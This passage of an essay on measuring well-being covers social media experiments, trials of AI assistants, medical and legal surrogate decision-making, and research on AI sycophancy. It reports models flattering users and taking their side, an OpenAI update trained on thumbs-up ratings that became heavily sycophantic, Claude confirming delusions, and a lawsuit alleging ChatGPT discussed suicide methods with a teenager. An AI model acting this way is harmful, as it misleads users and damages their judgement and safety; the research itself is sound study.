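The choices in these scenarios were hypothetical, so Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues studied a real one in *Can marginal rates of substitution be inferred from happiness data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train. The students also ranked the posts by how happy and satisfied they expected to be in them, and rated features such as prestige.

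The researchers used these answers to work out how much of one feature a student would give up for another. Suppose that a point of prestige makes up for losing two free evenings a week in a student's choices, but only half an evening in her expected happiness. Relative to free evenings, prestige then counts four times as much in her choices as in her expected happiness. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind.

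Benjamin and colleagues found that students' answers about life satisfaction implied trade-offs closer to their choices than their answers about happiness did, even when the happiness measure added up feelings over time. A student who expects to be tired but proud at a famous hospital might report low happiness and high life satisfaction. So part of the apparent conflict between choice and well-being comes from measuring well-being by mood, as a hedonist would.

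In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between happier lives and healthier ones. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people the healthy ones. This may be because people understand the value of what they have, or because they like to approve of their own lives. In either case, asking the public which measure should count may not settle the question, since the answer would depend partly on how happy and healthy people already were.

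### Predicting one's own feelings

Many psychologists think people are also bad at affective forecasting, or predicting their own feelings. *Ecological Engineering* attributes these errors to hedonic adaptation. People tend to get used to good and bad changes, but they overlook this when they imagine the future. The paper's main example is money. People strongly prefer higher incomes, yet richer people are only somewhat happier than poorer ones, and some of that difference arises because happy people go on to earn more.

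The example is weaker evidence of a forecasting error than it looks, because people may prefer a higher income without expecting it to make them happier. Respondents in the 2012 surveys sometimes chose an option while predicting that it would make them *less* happy. To show a forecasting error, researchers need to record a person's prediction and then ask how she feels after the event.

The measured error in people's predictions of their feelings depends on the questions asked, which is one reason psychologists disagree about its size. Suppose a man predicts that he would feel 3 out of 10 about losing his job. Three months after losing it, he tells a researcher that he feels 6 out of 10 in general. Some of the difference may be a forecasting error, but his second answer also reflects the rest of his life, including his new girlfriend. A fair test would ask the same question both times.

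A large error may also do no harm. If the man had predicted a happiness of 3 without the job and 8 with it, and the true figures were 6 and 7, he would have overestimated the difference fivefold and still been right to prefer keeping the job. The error would matter if he had to give something up to keep it. He might accept a move to another city that lowered his happiness by two points, when keeping the job raised it by only one.

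### A month without Facebook

The surveys compare choices with predicted well-being, while field experiments can change what people do and measure how they feel afterwards. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks and compared them with others who kept theirs. Deactivation cut Facebook use by an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a statistically significant but small gain that would move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile.

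For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020 and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks they paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this use. In a separate random assignment, they let some participants set daily time limits on their own apps, usually with no way to lift a limit until the next day.

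| Treatment | Duration when measured | Cut in daily use | Gain in well-being index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivating Facebook | 4 weeks | 60 minutes | 0.09 |
| Payment for using less | 3 weeks | 56 minutes | 0.09 |
| Self-set limits | Up to 6 weeks | 22 minutes | 0.04 |

The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of about 0.01 to 0.17 for the payments and −0.02 to 0.10 for the limits, so the limits may have had no effect on well-being. The result for the payments is also no longer significant at the usual level once Allcott and colleagues adjust for testing several outcomes. Most of the improvement was in concentration and freedom from distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

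Newer evidence points to an even smaller effect. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, report a 2025 study in which five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. Participants in all these experiments knew whether they had given something up, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should. The experiments also changed the habits of a few thousand scattered people, and someone who leaves Facebook while all her friends stay might miss more than she would if they left together.

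People's choices, however, suggest that they value social media highly. According to the same brief, estimates of what Americans would pay for a single platform, beyond anything it costs them, run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People who value a platform this much yet feel slightly better without it may be making a mistake, or they may use Facebook to follow the news or keep in touch with relatives and accept a slightly worse mood in exchange. A deactivation experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it takes the platform away from both kinds of user.

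### Paying to be restrained

The time limits help somewhat to distinguish two kinds of user. A user who knowingly accepts a worse mood for the sake of the news has no reason to stop herself from reading it tomorrow, but a user who expects to give in to temptation does. Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that restricts one's own future choices, such as a smoker leaving his cigarettes at home.

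Demand for the limits was high. Although they were optional, 89% of the people offered them set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such a limit in the last weeks of the experiment. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. When participants chose between the payment scheme and a fixed sum, 24% said they wanted to give themselves a reason to use their phones less, even if it earned them less money.

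Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, meaning use beyond what people would have chosen for themselves in advance. The payments in effect made an hour of use cost $2.50 and cut it by 56 minutes a day, so a cut of a full hour would take about $2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. In dollars per hour, the price that would have had the same effect is

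$$2.68 \times \frac{24.3}{60} \approx 1.09$$

They take this as the strength of temptation. Habit then multiplies its effect. After the payments stopped, people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. From this fading, the model implies that in the long run habit accounts for about 0.49 of each minute of use. Removing temptation would therefore cut use directly by 24.3 minutes, and the weaker habit would cut it further, until the total reduction in minutes a day was

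$$\frac{24.3}{1 - 0.49} \approx 48$$

Average use was 153 minutes, so the model attributes 31% of it to self-control problems.

That figure is an extrapolation. The limits cut use by 16% over the 12 weeks. If habit worked as it does in the model, their effect should have grown as old habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation may have faded. But most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%. Participants also vary widely around the average. In the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

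Roughly half of the time the limits saved went to other apps on the same phone. People also reported using the restricted services on other devices for about four more minutes a day. After both shifts, the total saving was only about six minutes a day, which may be one reason the limits did so little for well-being.

People can overuse a platform and still benefit greatly from it overall. Someone can watch two hours of videos, wish she had stopped after one, and still be glad the videos exist. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. That is well below the lowest estimate of what one platform is worth to those users.

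Accepting a commitment device is imperfect evidence of a mistake. Carrera and other economists found in 2021 that people sometimes accept them to please the experimenter or because they are choosing carelessly. Allcott and colleagues think this is less likely in their experiment, because participants kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter ones also reported more signs of addiction. But the surveys had guided people through setting limits, which probably increased take-up. Before the experiment, only 5% had used any app to restrict their phones, and even after trying the limits, about 42% would not give up anything to keep them.

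People who don't foresee temptation have no reason to pay for protection from it, so a lack of demand does not show that someone is choosing well, either. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 4% in repeated surveys, even though the researchers reminded them of their recent use each time.

The calculation also assumes that the right amount of use is whatever the person setting the limit thinks it is, much as Kleinberg and colleagues counted only the reflective system's preferences as the user's own. The participants' later reports give this assumption some support. Both treatments reduced signs of addiction such as losing sleep to the phone, and survey answers improved overall by two to three times as much among people who had been most interested in restricting their use at the start.

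Without that kind of follow-up, a commitment device shows only what a person wants her future self to do. Parfit's exhausted writer might pay for software that blocks everything on her computer except her manuscript. Her payment would be good evidence that she wants to work more, but it would not show that working more is good for her.

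## Trials and usage records of AI assistants

An AI assistant gives advice, so it can help or harm people through what they do after they close it, whereas a social media app affects people mainly while they are using it. Researchers have begun to run randomised trials in which they record how much people like an assistant and then check how those people are doing days or weeks later. AI companies hold records of real conversations, which cover far more people but include no comparison group.

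### A month with a warm or a cold assistant

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave 2,028 British adults an assistant to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant. To produce the versions, the researchers trained a steering vector *v*, a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations *h* towards friendly, relationship-building talk. They then added different amounts of it as the model wrote:

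$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The multiplier λ ranged from −1 to 1, and the model behaved normally at 0. Instructing the model to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can get a model to ignore its instructions. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and randomly chose whose assistant could see earlier conversations.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the assistant was on a 100-point scale. The warm versions (λ above 0) started 11 points ahead of the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation they led by 4. The gap narrowed because ratings of the warm versions fell by about 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold ones rose by about 0.19. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

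Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Kirk and colleagues point out that such ratings overestimate how much people will like a friendly model over time. But people still preferred the warm versions after a month, so a developer who waited four weeks would probably have made the same choice. People liked a moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) most, and liked the warmest version less. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as the trial's model at λ = 0.28.

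People also became more attached to the assistants over the weeks. Each week they reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and faster with warmer versions. Users of the warm versions averaged about 6 points higher on sadness and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less that the assistant understood them. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something after they stop liking it.

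Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether liking and sadness rose or fell over the month. For 23% of people, sadness rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of dependency. This pattern was about four percentage points more common with warm assistants than with cold ones, and the difference was about nine points when people also discussed personal matters. "Dependency" seems too strong a word for this. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access, and someone could fall into this group by ending the month a little sadder about leaving and liking the assistant a little less. The deadline does not explain the gap between warm and cold versions as easily, since everyone faced it. However, when people could spend extra time on a goodbye at the end, 44% did, with no average difference between the warm and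 cold versions.

A month with a warm assistant had little effect on well-being compared with a month with a cold one. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The interval for emotional health excludes an effect as large as the 0.09 that researchers found for a month without Facebook. People felt better right after talking to a warm assistant than after talking to a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this difference faded over the month.

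People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had only one conversation. Compared with that group, the political conversations seemed to have done some good and the personal ones no harm. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation study or the month-long one, and it isn't obvious why debating policy with a chatbot for a month would improve emotional health.

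Everyone in the month-long trial had an assistant, so the results don't show whether a lonely person is better off with a warm assistant than with none. Because the length of each session was fixed, the trial also couldn't test one of the main worries about AI companions, that people will spend time with them instead of with friends. Darwall's depressed man could talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day and still go out. If he could talk to it all evening, he might never get out of bed, or the chatbot might persuade him to call someone. To detect either effect, a trial would have to let people choose how long to talk.

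### Whether following the advice helps

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied what people do after a conversation with an AI. They recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group discussed their hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

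Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the assistant's advice. In the hobby group, where the assistant also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. People were not noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher. More than 60% followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes, and 62% of people with the most severe problems followed the advice they received. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it is encouraging for interests people don't know they have, because an adviser can't help with those if people act only on what they had already thought of.

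Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the second survey they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Among people who had followed advice, those in both groups were equally likely to think it had made them feel better.

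The full title of the paper goes on to say that following the advice does not improve people's well-being, but this is more than the trial can establish. The researchers randomly assigned the topic of conversation, not whether people followed the advice. Those who followed it after discussing a problem did improve by 0.11 more than those who didn't. Suppose that the advice caused the whole of that improvement. The problem group had 16 percentage points more followers than the hobby group, which would raise its average by only

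$$0.16 \times 0.11 \approx 0.02$$

The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. People who followed advice about their hobbies improved at least as much, so the 0.11 may have arisen because people who are ready to make changes, or who like to give researchers good news, report both following advice and feeling better.

Two or three weeks is also a short time in which to judge advice about a career or a marriage. Good advice could even lower a well-being score taken that soon, and so be counted as a failure. If the assistant had told Aethelred to see a cardiologist, he might have had a diagnosis by the time of the second survey and been miserable, although the advice might have saved his life.

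The trial found little sign of harm. A filter checked every reply before it reached the participant, and a manual review later judged 0.09% of the model's replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these replies. In every group, roughly 6 to 8% of people developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the clinical threshold by the second survey, so discussing problems with the assistant did not appear to increase the risk. These figures come from one short conversation per person with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, mostly about fairly ordinary problems, so they are a poor guide to what happens when someone in a crisis talks to a chatbot every night.

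### Assistants that know the user

Some participants had an assistant that could see their questionnaire answers and personal details. They followed its advice 77.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for people whose assistant could not see this information, and their later well-being was 0.05 higher. A small benefit is plausible, since a career adviser who knows a client's age and qualifications can make more practical suggestions. But these participants did no better than the people who had talked about their hobbies.

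Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation over a longer period. They report on 992 people who talked with an assistant about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's assistant kept no information about them, another group's had summaries of their previous conversations, and a third group's had a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand.

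Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the assistant and thought it more competent and more useful. The personalised versions did no better on any of these measures, and on the first day people were less receptive to their advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when an assistant they have just met seems to know them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant with summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. They also acknowledge that the personalised versions had different instructions, which may have caused the difference.

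After five days, people were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In two of the three groups, but not the one with questionnaire profiles, they had also become less comfortable asking people than they were before the study. Akbulut and colleagues think that an assistant that uses a profile may feel more like a machine, and so be a less natural substitute for a friend. If a change like this lasted, it could harm someone like Aethelred, whose friends might notice that he looked ill.

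But every group used a chatbot, so the decline could have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. Most of the outcomes were also self-reported, which can miss changes in behaviour. For example, the rate at which people shared personal details grew faster when the assistant remembered their conversations, but these people did not describe the conversations as more intimate than others did.

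### Assistants that take the user's side

An assistant with a lot of information about a user may also be able to predict what he would like to hear. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery from a model "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common it is in 11 leading models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took their side in 51% of cases.

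They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute like those on the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants described a real dispute of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering replies compared with the disapproving ones, on seven-point scales.

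| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with the adviser described as an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

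The effects were in the same direction but smaller when people discussed their own disputes, probably because they already had opinions about them. A friendly tone did not change how people judged the dispute. People trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much if they thought it came from an AI. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

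It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the flattery, because the comparison model disapproved of what people had done, which may have made them more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement. The "dependence" in the title refers only to people's trust in the model and how likely they said they were to use it again after one encounter, and nobody checked whether they did.

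It is harder to say whether the flattering model harmed people's interests. Cheng and colleagues treat unwillingness to make amends as a harm, and it is one for someone who has wronged a friend she wants to keep. But an apology can be morally right, and good for the person who receives it, without being good for the person who makes it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have owed no apology.

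The better objection is that the flattering models would have agreed with participants whatever view they held. An adviser who always gives the answer the client wants provides no information. Participants often did not notice this and described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

All of these effects appeared within a single session. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that longer exposure to flattering AI made people less satisfied with human company. Older models may also flatter more than newer ones. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models but has not disappeared.

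### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI explained the following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that it had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

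The update had scored well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so the company had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, but it is consistent with experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. The platform in Kleinberg's model went wrong by measuring how long people stayed. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings, which seem like a better measure because users give them to say directly that a reply was good, but these ratings still favoured replies that told people what they wanted to hear.

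In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Other families have since brought similar suits. Even if a court accepted the families' allegations, individual cases would not show how common such harm is.

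### Conversations that may weaken a user's own judgement

To estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly counted conversations with the *potential* for this. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

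| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

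Severe cases are rare, but assistants have many users. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

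The severe rates are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues checked the automated ratings against human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of severe still passes when a person would call the conversation moderate. Moderate cases in the "actions" row outnumber severe ones by about 50 to 1, so if the rating model had rated just 2% of truly moderate cases as severe, those errors could account for nearly every severe case. The researchers also warn against treating their figures as precise.

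Users mostly asked for the responses they got. In conversations about values, they asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude labelled people it knew only from the user's account as "toxic" or "narcissistic". In conversations about actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some came back to say they regretted it, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me". The study found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and that they had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot that wrote it.

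Disempowerment in this sense differs from harm to a person's interests. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, would do well to let a pharmacist choose the drink, and Sharma and colleagues agree that deferring to someone is not bad in itself. They compare it to relying on a doctor, who controls what the patient can take and much of what she knows about her illness. Such reliance is safe only if the doctor acts in her interest. A person can also have accurate beliefs, make her own judgements, act on her own values and still lead a miserable life. Teresa had broken bones but was not disempowered. The study is therefore evidence about whether people are running their own lives, which may be good for them in itself but is only part of their well-being.

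The study also measured only problems. It would rate a conversation in which Claude talked someone out of sending a disastrous email "none", the same as one in which Claude fixed a spreadsheet. Anthropic believes that most use of its assistant is beneficial, and this may well be true, but these figures cannot confirm it because nobody counted the benefits in the same way. The figures also do not show what users would have done without Claude. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is a narcissist might otherwise have asked her sister, who might have said yes with just as little evidence. To find out whether Claude made things worse, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who did not have access to it.

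Researchers outside AI companies have had little chance to examine usage records themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. It has run a pilot programme in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of how people use Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make conversations with disempowerment potential a larger share of the sample. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, so the new models are unlikely to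 be the only cause.

Ratings were higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential, but below average when there were signs that the user had acted against her values or adopted judgements that were not her own. When users had adopted false beliefs, ratings stayed above average, and most of these users kept those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Suppose a user wrongly thinks her colleagues are spying on her and is grateful to Claude for confirming it. She has an interest in learning the truth, but she does not recognise that interest. She would click thumbs-up and would probably tell a researcher that the conversation had helped her.

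## Legal and medical practice in acting for someone else

The user who is grateful to Claude for confirming that her colleagues are spying on her wants something different from what is good for her. Doctors, judges and trustees often have to choose between what a person wants and what is good for them. They have developed rules for making that choice, and researchers have tested how well people follow some of these rules.

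### A man who refused an amputation

In 2015, an English hospital trust asked a court for permission to amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man against his will. Mr B, as the court called him, had diabetes, and an infection had reached the bone. A surgeon expected him to die within a week or two without the operation. One doctor's "very approximate guess" was that he might live about three years with it.

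In England, an adult with mental capacity can refuse any treatment, for good reasons, bad reasons or none. Adults have capacity if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Making an unwise decision does not show that they lack it. Mr B, the patient in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (Jackson, 2015), had had a serious mental illness since his twenties and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. He thought his leg would get better if the staff let him use it, and he cut short any discussion of the pros and cons. The judge found that he lacked capacity to make the decision about his treatment, so someone else had to make it.

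Most American states tell someone deciding for a patient who lacks capacity to use substituted judgement, which means making the decision the patient would have made if he had capacity, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). For Mr B, the answer depends on how much we imagine changing about him. If he had kept his faith and merely learned that his leg could not heal, he would probably still have refused, since he told the judge, Jackson, "Even if I'm going to die, I don't want the operation." If he had never been ill, nobody knows what he would have wanted. Jackson thought that imagining Mr B without his illness and beliefs was as meaningless as speaking of "an unmusical Mozart".

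England uses a best-interests standard instead. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever decides must consider all the relevant circumstances. In particular, the decision-maker must

- consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when,
- involve him in the decision as fully as is practicable,
- consider his past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything he wrote down when he had capacity,
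- consider the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably influence him if he had capacity,
- consult his carers and anyone he has named, where practicable, and
- not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death, if the treatment would keep him alive.

The Mental Capacity Act does not define best interests. According to its official notes, the test is objective and differs from substituted judgement, and none of the factors the Act lists has automatic priority.

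Jackson began from a strong presumption that it is in a person's interests to stay alive. Mr B's death was avoidable, his life before he went into hospital had seemed acceptable to him, and he might have adapted to losing a foot. Against this, he had opposed amputation for about a year, and staff would have had to sedate him for the operation and for some time afterwards. He would never have lived in his own home again, and recovery would have taken up much of the time he had left. An independent psychiatrist supported the operation "by a very fine margin", then told the court that he did not know where the balance lay. The Official Solicitor, who represented Mr B, also narrowly favoured operating. Jackson visited Mr B in hospital, talked to him for over an hour, and refused permission.

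Mr B's wishes mattered to this decision for two reasons. They helped predict how he would fare, because a man who thought the amputation was against God's will might never recover from it mentally. Jackson also gave them weight in their own right, as part of the independence and dignity Mr B still had. A hedonist could accept only the first reason, while an objective-list theorist who thinks that running one's own life is good for a person could accept both.

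The trust's lawyer argued that Mr B's wishes deserved very little weight because they were closely connected with his illness. Jackson replied that there is no fixed limit, high or low, on the weight of an incapable person's wishes. But he opposed a proposal to make such wishes decisive unless there was good reason to depart from them, because he thought people would argue about what counted as a good reason.

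The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), went much further and called on governments to stop using the best-interests standard for adults. It wants them to help people with disabilities make their own decisions and to respect those decisions, even risky ones. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences. The Committee also rejects capacity tests like the one Mr B failed, arguing that they discriminate and that nobody can accurately assess the inner workings of another mind. Since Mr B's refusal was clear, this standard would have settled his case without any weighing.

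The standard is harder to apply when a person's wishes are unclear or conflict. In *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, Skowron (2019) points out that the Committee has said little about how to find the best interpretation, and argues that "best" does not just mean "most accurate". Suppose a woman has always wanted doctors to do everything they can to keep her alive. A toxic infection has left her confused for the past week, and she now refuses the same operation.

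| Standard | Mr B | The confused woman |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgement | Probably no operation | Operate |
| Best interests | No operation, in the judge's clear view, though the psychiatrist and the Official Solicitor narrowly favoured one | Almost certainly operate |
| Will and preferences | No operation | Unclear, because her refusal conflicts with her settled wishes |

She could have prevented the problem by writing down in advance what she wanted and when the instruction should take effect, as the Committee encourages.

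The Committee originally described "substitute decision-making", which it wants to abolish, as a system that removes someone's legal capacity, allows others to appoint a decision-maker *and* relies on objective best interests. A correction by the United Nations (2018) changed the "and" to "or", so a system with any one of these features now counts. Many countries still have such systems. In 2025 the Committee criticised Finland for doing too little to replace its own (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

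### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Substituted judgement depends on a prediction, which researchers can test. They typically ask a patient what treatment she would want in an imagined emergency, then ask her relative to guess her answer. Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and found that the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

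Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a crude rule, based on opinion surveys, that treats all patients alike. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates who were relatives and had known the patients for years, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

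Raw percentages can make surrogates look better than they are. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, patients chose whether to have a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and surrogates guessed "yes" equally often. Guesses made at random in those proportions would match in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1%, of cases. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the surrogates achieved:

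$$\kappa = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In another scenario, about joining a drug trial, kappa was −0.02.

In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) found the same problem when they surveyed 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 and over about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share of exactly right answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question. Respondents did best on whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. But about 95% said they would refuse it themselves, so guessing "refuse" for everybody would have been right more often than the respondents were. About a tenth said they had no idea whether their partner would refuse. Almost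 42% could not say whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner.

People who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well got about 0.7 more answers right out of 11 than those who said they didn't. The average score was 5.1. The evidence on discussing preferences is also more encouraging than the review suggests. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, although the median accuracy across the studies it covers is only 71%.

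Relatives don't always try to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of using an algorithm to predict a patient's wishes. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. We can't score their decisions for accuracy because there is no answer from the patient to check them against.

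Some researchers hope AI can predict patients' choices more accurately. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on a patient's own writing and records, partly because critics thought predicting from people's age or religion failed to respect them as individuals. They report that an early prototype by other researchers, which used somewhat different methods, was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as a relative. A much better predictor would make substituted judgement more accurate, but it would still predict only what the patient would have chosen.

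### What doctors think patients want

A patient who can speak for herself may still get a treatment she would not have chosen with better information. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) describes Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer. She dreaded surgery but had a mastectomy because her surgeon insisted. Afterwards she talked to a friend of the same age who had chosen hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan would have done the same if she had known she could. She regretted the operation but never mentioned it again, so her surgeon had no way of learning that he had made a mistake.

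Mulley and colleagues say a doctor makes a preference diagnosis when she infers a patient's informed preference, meaning what the patient would choose if fully informed. They call a wrong inference a preference misdiagnosis. They think the preference diagnosis matters about as much as the medical diagnosis, and they cite a 2010 study of breast cancer to show how badly doctors can do it.

| Top priority | Doctors' estimate of patients who hold it | Patients who report it |
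|---|---|---|
| Keeping the breast | 71% | 7% |
| Living as long as possible (patients considering chemotherapy) | 96% | 59% |

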